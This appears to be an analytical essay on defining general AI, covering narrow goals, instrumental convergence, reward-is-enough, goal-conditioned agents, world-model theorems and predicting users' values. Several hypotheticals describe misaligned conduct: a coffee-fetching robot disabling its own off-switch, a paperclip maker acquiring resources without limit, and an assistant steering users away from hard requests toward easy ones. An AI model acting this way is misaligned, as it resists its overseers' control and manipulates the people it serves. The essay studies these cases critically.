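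Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities it searches. More computing power would help it search that set but would not lead it to look for tactics elsewhere.

This is right about chess engines. When AlphaZero plays chess, it chooses between legal moves, none of which can disable a power switch. Omohundro's robot chooses between physical actions and understands that some of them affect how much chess it will play. We could describe both goals as "play good chess", but only the engine's goal belongs to a closed domain. Any subgoals the engine has, such as winning a pawn or protecting its king, are within chess. The first premise is therefore false of the engine, and its success at chess is no evidence that it is general.

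The paperclip maker is a better case for the argument if its target is high enough. One factory machine can make thousands of paperclips a day by bending wire. But if a paperclip weighs a gram, making 10¹⁶ of them a year would take 10 billion tonnes of metal, about five times the world's annual steel production. The system would have to expand mining, transport and energy supplies, and deal with people who wanted the steel for other uses.

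Ngo's 2020 report mentions an agent that trades stocks very well without understanding how its trading affects society. Its goal of making money is simple to state, and its effects could be enormous, but its abilities might be limited to finding patterns in prices and placing orders. A system can therefore cause large changes without being general.

One reply is that a trader that understood society would do better in the long run, because it could account for wars, elections and new laws when they affected prices. This is plausible for investments that last years but not for trades that last milliseconds, where thinking about politics would only slow it down. The narrow trader might still fail after a war or legal change unlike anything in its data. Whether it is "reliable" depends on the circumstances it has to handle, and the more varied they are, the stronger the argument that it needs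 general ability.

Evolution by natural selection is the most common example of a narrow criterion producing general intelligence. Selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and it eventually produced people, who can learn mathematics and build aircraft. But it also produced bacteria, which reproduce very successfully with few abilities. Organisms can therefore reproduce without varied subgoals, so reproduction doesn't satisfy the first premise. The human case shows only that selection for reproduction can lead to general ability in some environments.

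### Size and variety

Ngo wrote that AI systems might not have goals large enough in scale for instrumental convergence to make them dangerous. One response is that a system's main goal drives what it learns, so the main goal of a generally intelligent system must at least be large enough to require general intelligence.

That would be true if the system had acquired all its abilities by pursuing that goal. But a system might acquire them another way, such as by training on a lot of text, and only then get a small goal like fetching coffee. People with wide abilities sometimes want only a quiet life. The orthogonality thesis also implies that a highly intelligent system could have a small goal.

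How much general ability a goal requires depends mostly on how varied the obstacles are, rather than on how large the goal is. Moving a mountain of sand one kilometre is a large task, but it only requires repeating the same few actions. Persuading a hostile government to return one stolen painting would change the world very little, but it might take knowledge of law, history and diplomacy, as well as the ability to judge people.

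### Doing every part of one task

The forum post *Horizontal vs vertical generality* distinguishes *horizontal generality*, the ability to contribute to many tasks, from *vertical generality*, the ability to complete one task with little outside help. A calculator has a lot of horizontal generality because it can help with accounting, engineering and cooking. Animals and plants have vertical generality because they can survive and reproduce without much assistance.

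Building a skyscraper involves acquiring land, getting permission, digging foundations and pouring concrete, among many other subtasks. The post ignores the physical work and counts only the thinking. If a task needs m cognitive subtasks and a system can do s of them, its vertical generality for that task is

s / m

and its horizontal generality is the number of tasks for which s is greater than zero. Suppose a skyscraper takes 200 cognitive subtasks. A calculator that can do ten of them has a vertical generality of 5%. A system that can do 190 has 95%, but if nobody helps it with the other ten, and one of these is getting permission to build, there will be no skyscraper.

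The argument from narrow goals is mainly an argument for vertical generality. A system that could do everything needed to build a skyscraper could also do much of the work for a bridge or a hospital, since these also involve budgets, contracts and structural calculations. A system with vertical generality at such a task therefore also has a good deal of horizontal generality. This is not true of every task. In the post's example, which lists three tasks, a cat can do everything involved in being a cat but contributes nothing to skyscrapers or AI businesses.

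A commenter on the post suggested that an AI that could do all of OpenAI's research and development without human help would be general vertically but not horizontally, because it might be unable to drive a car or hold a conversation in real time. Someone replied that such an AI might not even be fully general vertically if people still had to maintain its hardware and supply its electricity. However, cats also depend on outside sources of air and food. The commenter proposed that the AI could pay for its own electricity and computing by selling access to improved versions of itself.

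Vertical generality thus depends on which kinds of help we count as part of the environment. It also depends on how finely we divide the task, for the same reason that a system's score on a list of tasks depends on how we count them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that an agent can handle many subgoals without working in many domains.

| | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | GC.2 | G.1 |
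| ChatGPT-3.5 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | GC.4 | G.3 |

Waymo's car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. It therefore rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity, but lower for generality because its subgoals all concern driving. Having many subgoals is evidence of generality only if they require different kinds of ability.

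### Is reward enough?

Even if a narrow goal requires general ability, training a system on that goal might not produce it. Silver and colleagues are optimistic that it would. Their "reward-is-enough" hypothesis is that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as ways for an agent to maximise reward in its environment. The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total or average over time.

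For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again and social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, understand conversations that help predict future mess and encourage children to make less of it. On this view, nobody has to train each ability separately, because a complicated enough environment makes them all useful.

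They expect many different rewards to have this effect, so they think the choice of reward matters less than the richness of the environment. AlphaZero's only reward was for winning, but in Go it learned to balance influence and territory, which researchers had struggled to program. They acknowledge that Go is a simple environment compared with the natural world.

Separately from the hypothesis, Silver and colleagues conjecture that agents learning by trial and error would acquire general intelligence in practice. They do not guarantee how quickly this would happen, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. The pebble collector shows why the distinction matters. Founding a company might bring in far more pebbles than walking along a beach, but the agent would get none of them until it had taken thousands of correct steps. An agent that learned from its own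 successes might become very good at walking along the beach and never discover a better method.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents give no specific evidence for their repeated claim that reward is enough. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, which shows that squirrels' abilities are useful but not that maximising a reward produced them. It applies less to AlphaZero, which learned its abilities from a reward for winning, though only in board games.

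Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as an agent's reward. They accept that maximising such a reward could lead an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate others and develop a language. But they think intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives, and that adding these together with fixed weights rules out some good compromises.

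Suppose a delivery robot can adopt one of three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a compromise scores 4 for each. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that add up to 1, the compromise always gets 4, while at least one of the extreme policies gets 5 or more. So no choice of weights makes the robot prefer the compromise, even if its owner does. Its designers could fix this by rewarding it according to the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number. But a single number cannot represent some priorities, such as an absolute priority for one continuously varying quantity over another.

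According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can represent only goals that an agent can compare and trade off against each other. An agent with two goals it could not compare would not have one narrow main goal.

Vamplew and colleagues also object that an agent that has seen only one reward signal has no basis for adapting when the reward changes. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner used to care about cleanliness and now cares mostly about quiet. A robot that had separately tracked how its actions affected noise could adjust almost immediately, while one that had learned only which actions earned a high overall score would have to start learning again. Silver and colleagues note that an agent can also learn to predict its observations, and a robot that had learned to predict noise could reuse that knowledge. General ability therefore depends partly on whether the agent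 learns about more than its reward.

The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* explains why some learning has to be independent of the main reward. In its example, a man called Ned goes camping in the Australian outback, hears something scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If this unpleasant experience trained every part of his brain to avoid repeating it, he would be less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also be less likely to open his eyes when he heard scuttling or to recognise a spider when he saw one.

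AlphaZero avoids this problem in the same way. Its training rewards accurate estimates of who will win, not optimistic ones, even though the estimates are meant to help it win. So a system may have one overall objective while its parts have others. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' view, because they leave open how an agent learns and allow it to divide the problem into parts.

### Training in one domain

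Recent experiments with language models have tested whether reinforcement learning in one domain improves performance in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how computer environments respond to an agent's actions, using only data from command-line terminals. The model's scores also improved on the three other types of environment.

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
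| Terminal (the only one in this stage of training) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The gains appeared within ten steps of training. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reported similar effects with puzzles. Models trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, although they did poorly at the games themselves. Training on logic also improved performance on graph problems by 9.1%.

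Transfer was less even in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved considerably at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when they trained on those directly. The last three domains were also less common in the models' pretraining text. This suggests that the narrow training partly brought out abilities the models already had.

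The training environment also matters, as Silver and colleagues would expect. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents generalized better to unfamiliar environments if they had trained in ones that were rich in information and required complicated planning. Even adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agents saw during training improved their performance in other environments.

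These experiments show that narrow training can improve other abilities in a system that is already broad. They don't test the strong form of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that a single reward could give a system those abilities from scratch, because the models had learned from enormous amounts of text before the reinforcement learning began.

### Predicting the next word

The earlier training on text also has a single narrow objective. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability p to each possible next word, and training reduces the average of

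−log₂ p(the actual next word)

Predicting the next word is a simple objective, and the model can only act by choosing words, so the task is as restricted in form as chess. But text can be about anything, so predicting it well requires knowledge of many domains.

Suppose one word in every thousand depends on knowing some chemistry, and learning the chemistry raises the probability the model gives to the correct word from 10% to 80%. The quantity above falls by 3 for that word, but by only 0.003 on average over all words. Training can still reward this tiny improvement, along with thousands of others like it, if the model is trained on enough text. A skill that affects only one word in a billion would influence training much less.

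This is why Agüera y Arcas, in his interview with Musser, called language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it brings much broader abilities. GPT-2 and GPT-3's success at tasks other than prediction is evidence for this. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

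In 2021, Silver and colleagues doubted that predicting text would be enough. They argued that prediction alone gives a system no reason to choose one action over another, and that existing text can't cover every new situation. For example, they thought a large collection of data about squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. The success of today's models shows that a narrow objective can provide a large part of a system's general ability. But because developers now commonly add reinforcement learning after training on text, it doesn't show how far prediction alone could have gone.

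This claim is about how a language model is trained, not what goals it has. A model whose main goal was to predict text might try to make conversations repetitive so that they were easier to predict. But training a model to predict text doesn't necessarily give it that goal, just as natural selection did not give people the single goal of reproducing. Vamplew and colleagues point out that organisms pursue food, water, social contact and much else, and don't need to represent reproduction internally as a goal.

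| | Training objective | Main goal | Range of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZero's chess player** | Predict results and match the search's moves | Winning, if it has one | Chess only |
| **Language model** | Predict the next word, often followed by other training | Unclear | Wide |
| **Human being** | Reproduction, if we count natural selection as training | Several | Wide |
| **Imagined paperclip maker** | Not specified | Making paperclips | Wide, if the target is high |

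Language models and people are evidence that a narrow *objective* can lead to general ability, but neither is a clear example of a general system with one narrow *main goal*. The paperclip maker would be, but it is imaginary. Training can even turn a subgoal into a main goal. Ngo suggested that an agent that had always been rewarded for accumulating resources might come to want as many resources as possible for their own sake.

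### Goals with a limit

Another objection is that most useful tasks are bounded, like those of Drexler's AI services, and so don't require open-ended subgoals. If all the work people want done is bounded in this way, a system could do it without planning to acquire a mine or a company.

Bostrom replies that even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead a system to acquire resources without limit. A system that maximised its chance of success could check that it had made 32, check again, and then gather more resources for further checks. Each check would raise its confidence less than the one before, but the system would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

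His condition about the downside of checking is important, because even a small downside would make the system stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has miscounted, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of error. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, and so on. If the downside of each check is equivalent to losing 0.0001 percentage points, the system would stop after four checks, because the fifth would add only 0.00009. It would also stop if its goal were to be 99% sure of having made 32 paperclips.

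Small goals can still lead to some of the subgoals that worry Bostrom and Omohundro. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* recounts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot asked to fetch coffee disables its own off-switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But the robot would need to survive only until it delivered the coffee. If nobody was likely to use the off-switch, disabling it could slightly improve the robot's chance of success, but the task would not require it.

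Bounded tasks can require many kinds of ability, although the objection is right that they don't generally *require* subgoals of unlimited scale. A coffee robot that worked in the same office every day could follow a fixed route and press the same button. If it had to fetch coffee in any city, it might find the café closed, the street flooded or the cashier unable to understand it, and its designers could not list every such problem beforehand. It would need a wide range of abilities to deal with these problems, even though its goal each time would be only one cup of coffee.

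## Generality as the ability to take on any goal

Under another definition, a system is *general over goals* if people can give it any main goal in some wide class and it then pursues that goal competently. The imagined paperclip maker is not general in this sense. It could buy steel, design machines and argue in court to make paperclips, but nobody could get it to run a hospital instead.

Legg and Hutter's measure also covers many goals, since each of their environments has its own reward, but their agent has to learn from experience what earns the reward, whereas here someone states the goal.

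| | Range of subgoals | Goals that people can give it |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZero's chess player** | Chess only | None beyond winning at chess |
| **Robot that can drive to any square of a small maze** | Routes only | Any square of the maze |
| **Imagined paperclip maker** | Wide | None beyond making paperclips |
| **Language model that follows instructions** | Wide | Almost anything people can put into words, with uneven success |
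| **Adult human** | Wide | Wide, but may refuse |

The maze robot accepts every goal in its class, but the class is tiny. Anyone who calls a system general in this sense therefore has to specify the class of goals, just as they would have to list the tasks if they were defining generality by tasks.

### A system that nobody can redirect

There is a good case for calling the paperclip maker general anyway. Its planner must already accept many different goals, such as finding steel or winning a lawsuit. If it would build a hospital to keep its miners healthy, it can build hospitals and lacks only a reason to build one for us, which we could provide by offering it steel in exchange. People refuse goals too, and a surgeon is no less intelligent for refusing to do other people's accounts.

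One argument against calling a system general if it only pursues one goal, such as making paperclips, is that someone who wants a general-purpose assistant has no use for abilities that serve only that goal. There is also less reason to believe the system has such abilities, because it need not have learned anything its goal didn't require. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for a single reward does not contain full information about its environment. A policy that picks one of five actions in each of 20 states can carry at most 20 log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information, whereas describing how the environment responds takes 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

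The paperclip maker is best described as general in its abilities but not in the goals it can take on. The range of goals matters more to a buyer, while the system's abilities matter more to anyone worried about what it might do. Those abilities are more worrying because nobody can redirect it.

A system's builders may be able to choose its goal even when its users cannot. The forum post *GPT x Paperclip Maximizer Analyzing AGI and Final Goals* imagines a system like AlphaGo with the natural world in place of the board, and treats giving it a final goal as the easy part. If the builders could have chosen any goal, their design is general over goals even though each finished system is not. AlphaZero's algorithm can similarly be trained to play chess, shogi or Go, though each trained copy plays only one of them.

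### Goals as an input

An ordinary policy takes in the current state s and returns an action. A *goal-conditioned* policy also takes in a goal g, so the same system can act differently in the same state if its goal changes.

A *value function* estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind proposed universal value functions, V(s, g), which take a goal g as well as a state s. One network can estimate values for many goals, including some it was not trained on, provided that similar goals have similar values.

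A robot in the centre of a three-by-three grid can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, so a square d steps from the goal has a value of 0.9ᵈ. The table gives the value of the square each move leads to.

| Move from the centre | Goal: top right corner | Goal: top left corner |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.9 | 0.9 |
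| Right | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Left | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A robot that only goes to the top right corner can treat "up" and "right" as the same, because both bring it one step closer. If it may have to go to either corner, it must distinguish all four moves. An outsider who had both columns and the values of the nine squares could work out where each move leads.

Richard Sutton and colleagues had already extended value functions in another direction in 2011. Their *general value functions* predict the total of any signal the agent can measure, under any policy and up to any stopping point. For example, one might predict that the robot will bump into a wall four times if it starts in the centre and moves right five times. Because the signal doesn't have to be reward, an agent can use these functions to store knowledge that its current goals don't require but a later one might.

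### Goal-completeness

Liron Shapira (2023) calls an AI *goal-complete* if it can take any goal and act to "effectively steer the future" towards it. The name is based on *Turing-complete*, which describes a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

Shapira recounts in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* that the makers of early video games such as Breakout designed a special circuit for each game. Manufacturers now put a general-purpose chip in almost everything, including toothbrushes, and install a program that tells it what to do. Shapira expects AI to develop in the same way, towards a system that can pursue any goal, with the particular goal specified separately.

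A commenter on the post used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system can be good at arbitrary goals, most of which would specify the position of every atom in the universe. Shapira replied that most Turing machines would print something like 10¹⁰⁰ nearly random digits, which no real computer could do either, yet people still find Turing-completeness useful. This is a fair reply, but it implies that "arbitrary" can't mean every goal.

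The same reader asked about a machine that acts at random for ever and so eventually achieves any goal by chance. Shapira accepted that this would be a degenerate case, so the definition depends mostly on what "effectively" means. The analogy with computers is weakest here. A machine either is Turing-complete or isn't, because a slow computer eventually gives the same answer as a fast one, but a robot that moves too slowly to catch a falling glass fails at its goal. Another, related comment was that pursuing a goal has no single correct output.

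Goal-completeness comes in degrees, and Shapira sets a rather low standard for people. Shapira counts humans as goal-complete because many people in the smartest quarter can make plans that should do much better than chance for a very broad range of goals. A plan can beat chance and still fail badly, as most people's plan for running a hospital would.

A computer engineer raised a more practical doubt, arguing that general-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and so reliable that their extra complexity did no harm. Even then, the designer of one water heater added a fuse in case the chip left the heat on. AI is much less reliable, so the engineer expected companies to restrict or narrow general systems before letting them control anything important. Shapira saw no reason why a goal-complete AI should be less reliable than a narrow one, but offered little evidence beyond the history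 of chips. The engineer may well be right about what companies should do, but an unreliable system could still pursue a wide range of goals.

### What an agent with many goals must know

In the grid, with a second goal, the robot had to distinguish moves that it could otherwise have confused. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved much more generally that an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

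*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean a set of estimates P̂, one for each probability P that action a in state s will lead to state s′.

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
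- The agent always knows the current state and never chooses at random.
- A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, next or eventually. People can string simple goals into sequences and join sequences with "or". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

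For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of carrying out a ten-step repair *or* finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can extract estimates that satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The next table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
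|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

The error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, since guessing 0.5 for a probability can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. For goals with 10,001 parts, a tenth of the best possible success rate is enough.

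The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a lever pays out with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't tell anyone what it has learned about the lever. We ask it either to press the green button and then get *at most* k payouts from ten pulls, or to press the red button and then get *more than* k. Its first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The chance of at most two payouts is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so as we raise k from zero, an optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.3. If the agent's failure rate were 0.5, it could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

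The proof requires the agent to be competent only at goals of this either-or form. To be competent at this fairly small set of goals, an agent must acquire the information for an accurate world model, which is enough, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

An agent can contain the knowledge needed for a new goal without being able to use it. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to certain positions, using only four goals. They extracted a world model from its value estimates and trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies were nearly optimal at making the arm reach certain speeds, which had never been a goal of the original agent. The original agent's knowledge was useful for these new goals only after the researchers had extracted it and done more training.

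Letcher and colleagues also found that it takes more goals to recover a model of a less predictable world. In a grid of four connected rooms, they recovered an almost perfect model from one goal when moves always worked, from four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported.

### Limits and later work

Richens and colleagues proved that agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception, because such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing definite about any of the probabilities. Rare events are another limitation. If P is 0.001, an agent with no failures at depth 101 may still be wrong about it by more than four times its value. The agent could therefore be competent at long goals and have learned almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

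*General agents contain world models* claims only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is the more accurate verb.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. The failure rate then has to be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also noticed that the bets have no deadline, so once the agent has pressed a button it can act at random and still do as well as possible. The goals in the proof therefore test whether an agent knows the odds far more than whether it can get anything done.

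A more serious problem is the assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a suboptimal agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some long enough goal at which the agent does worse. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent steps has only about 37% of the best possible chance at the whole sequence. The theorem still holds, because its proof needs only the bets, but few real agents will meet the assumption as stated.

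Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed their test, and it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where it had failed, it often went round in circles. The method is awkward because the tester must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to certify that the agent knows it.

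In experiments, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth. The theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents, but the models extracted from them were still accurate on average. Nayebi later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) that a low *average* failure rate over the bets is enough for a guarantee. Nayebi also showed that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves some questions open. If two levers each pay out half the time, the probabilities don't determine whether the left lever would have paid out on an occasion when the agent pulled the right lever.

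These results concern only what the goals test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) finds that an agent able to achieve a limited set of goals has a partial world model, which covers the actions relevant to those goals. A wider range of goals can also require memory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two office buildings have identical corridors, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that reliably gets out of both must remember something from earlier that distinguishes the buildings.

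### "Do what the user asks"

Richens and colleagues count following instructions among the goals their theorem covers. "Do what the user asks" is as short as "make paperclips", and a system could have it as its only main goal. But it is an unusual goal because the user decides what it involves, which may be translating a letter today and planning a hospital tomorrow. A system with this one fixed main goal is therefore also general over the goals it takes on.

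We can redescribe any goal-conditioned agent in this way. If we treat the request g as part of the state of the world, the many rewards for different goals become a single fixed reward, r(s, g), for doing whatever g specifies. The number of main goals a system has therefore depends partly on how we describe it, much as the number of tasks on a list does. But redescribing the paperclip maker would not let anyone give it a different goal.

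The two descriptions can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 60% of tax returns and 99% of poems. If its goal is to satisfy as many requests as possible, it has a reason to talk its user out of the tax return and into a poem. If it only pursues whatever goal it currently has, it has no such reason, because it has no goal until the user asks for something. Knowing that developers trained an assistant to follow instructions doesn't tell us which kind it is, since a training objective need not become the system's main goal.

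Real assistants take on fewer goals than their abilities would allow, because developers train them to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons. They are also limited by how fully people describe what they want. Someone who asks for a birthday party that their mother will enjoy has given the assistant a goal but left out most of what it needs to know about her.

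## Whether generality includes modelling the values of many users

People rarely tell an AI assistant everything they want, so the assistant has to predict the rest. *Modelling* someone's values means being able to predict what they want or approve of. A system could be excellent at science and programming and still do this badly, and it is unclear whether we should then call it general.

### Four abilities

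Suppose an AI assistant writes the weekly work schedule for three people at a clinic. Ana wants Wednesday afternoons off, Ben wants as many hours as possible, and Chloe wants the same hours every week. The assistant might have any of four abilities.

- **Predicting what one person wants.** It expects Ana to object to a Wednesday afternoon shift.
- **Predicting what many different people want.** It makes a different prediction for each person, and the predictions are right. An assistant that expected everyone to want Wednesdays off would be right about Ana and wrong about Ben.
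- **Acting on each person's wants.** It gives Ben the extra hours and keeps Chloe's week the same, as far as the clinic's needs allow.
- **Sharing those wants.** It wants Ana to have her Wednesdays for her sake, and not because somebody told it to please her.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. An assistant whose goal was to cut the wage bill might predict all three people's wants perfectly and use the predictions to find who would tolerate the worst shifts. Another assistant could let the staff trade shifts on a board, which would give them much of what they want without predicting anything. A kind colleague may want Ana to be happy but not know what would make her happy.

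### The argument for including it

The case for making this part of generality starts from the work that people do.

1. A general system does, or can learn to do, the tasks that people do.
2. Those tasks include teaching, managing, mediating and caring for others.
3. Nobody can do these well without predicting what particular people want.
4. A general system can therefore predict, or learn to predict, what particular people want.

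A system could fail at a few human tasks and still be general in the weaker sense. But teaching, management and care make up a large share of paid work, so a system that was very bad at all of them would do poorly on most lists based on human jobs. Nilsson's sample of jobs for his employment test included marriage counsellor, and a marriage counsellor has to predict what each of two people wants when they disagree.

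Only some parts of this work require such predictions to be done well. A recorded lecture can teach thousands of people whom the lecturer has never met. But a private tutor does better by noticing that one student wants to understand calculus and another only wants to pass the exam. A nurse whose patient can't speak relies even more on predicting what the patient wants.

When people can speak, the assistant could ask them what they want. Asking is often best, but it replaces only some of the predicting. Suppose a shift that Ana dislikes causes her ten units of annoyance, and a question causes her one. If the probability that she would accept the shift is p, assigning it without asking causes her 10(1 − p) units on average, so the assistant should ask only if p is below 0.9. To apply this rule, it has to estimate p, which means predicting what Ana wants. People's answers can also change, and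 they may not know in advance how much they will mind working on Sundays.

Another objection is that a system that could do all of mathematics, but nothing else, might seem general enough. It would be general within mathematics, a much wider field than chess. But most definitions of general AI refer to human tasks or economically valuable ones, and this system could not run a clinic, teach a nervous pupil or settle a quarrel between neighbours. Someone who calls it general is using a narrower list of tasks, which is legitimate if they say so.

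The argument also supports only a limited conclusion. Doing these jobs requires predicting what people want and, to some extent, acting on it, since a manager who predicts what the staff want and ignores it is not managing well. It does not require sharing those wants, or predicting what millions of people want, which no manager can do. A human manager learns what perhaps a few dozen colleagues want, and can usually do the same with new colleagues after changing jobs.

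### What the definitions require

Several published definitions mention social understanding, but they give it different weight. Burnell and colleagues require a system to beat the median person on all ten of their faculties, including social cognition. Morris and colleagues count social understanding among their metacognitive tasks, which may or may not be required. Hendrycks and colleagues test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend, as one part of on-the-spot reasoning, a domain worth 10% of the total score.

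OpenAI's charter doesn't mention social understanding, though "most economically valuable work" includes many jobs that depend on it. Legg and Hutter don't require it either. Some of their environments could contain other agents, but an agent that misunderstood them would lose only a little of its score if those environments were complex. None of these definitions includes a separate test of whether a system can predict what many different people want. Tests of theory of mind often concern beliefs, such as where someone thinks a hidden toy is, and a system could pass them without being able to tell that a particular worker would rather have regular hours than more money.

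The readings of "general" also differ on when a system must have the ability. The table shows what each reading would require of the assistant when a fourth person, Dev, joins the clinic.

| | What the assistant must be able to do | What happens when Dev joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Repertoire reading** | Predict people's wants now, if the list includes work that depends on it | It must do well with whatever information the test supplies about him |
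| **Learnability reading** | Learn each new person's wants within a stated budget | It may get his first few weeks wrong |
| **Transfer** | Use what it has learned about other people | It gets his first week roughly right after a short conversation |

The learnability reading is the easiest to satisfy, because it does not require a system to know anything about its users beforehand. But the budget matters more here than for most tasks. Developers can collect a million games of chess, but Dev will not answer a million questions, and what he wants might change before he finished.

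### Predicting what one person will say

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model could predict the answers of 1,052 individual American adults. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave the model some of this information and had it predict answers they had held back. Participants repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The researchers have since revised the work using Claude Opus 5.5.

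| What the model knew | Survey answers predicted correctly | Personality traits (correlation) | Choices in games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The same people two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *0.95* | *0.21* |

Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics barely improved the predictions. The interview and survey together closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic predictions and the consistency of people's own answers. Even with 80% of the interview removed at random, the model predicted 67.1% of survey answers correctly, which suggests that a much shorter conversation would give most of the benefit.

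In the games, players had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. The extra information didn't improve predictions of their choices, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have worked about as well. People's accounts of their values may not reveal how they behave when money is at stake, so survey answers shouldn't be treated as a complete guide to what people want.

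Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. To measure accuracy, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

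The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, slightly above the 0.746 of a model given only demographics and the 0.734 of a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was also low, at 0.20, although this was higher than the 0.15 from demographics alone. Accuracy can be high when most people give similar answers, whereas the correlation measures how well the model predicts differences between people, which an assistant needs to do to treat Ana and Ben differently.

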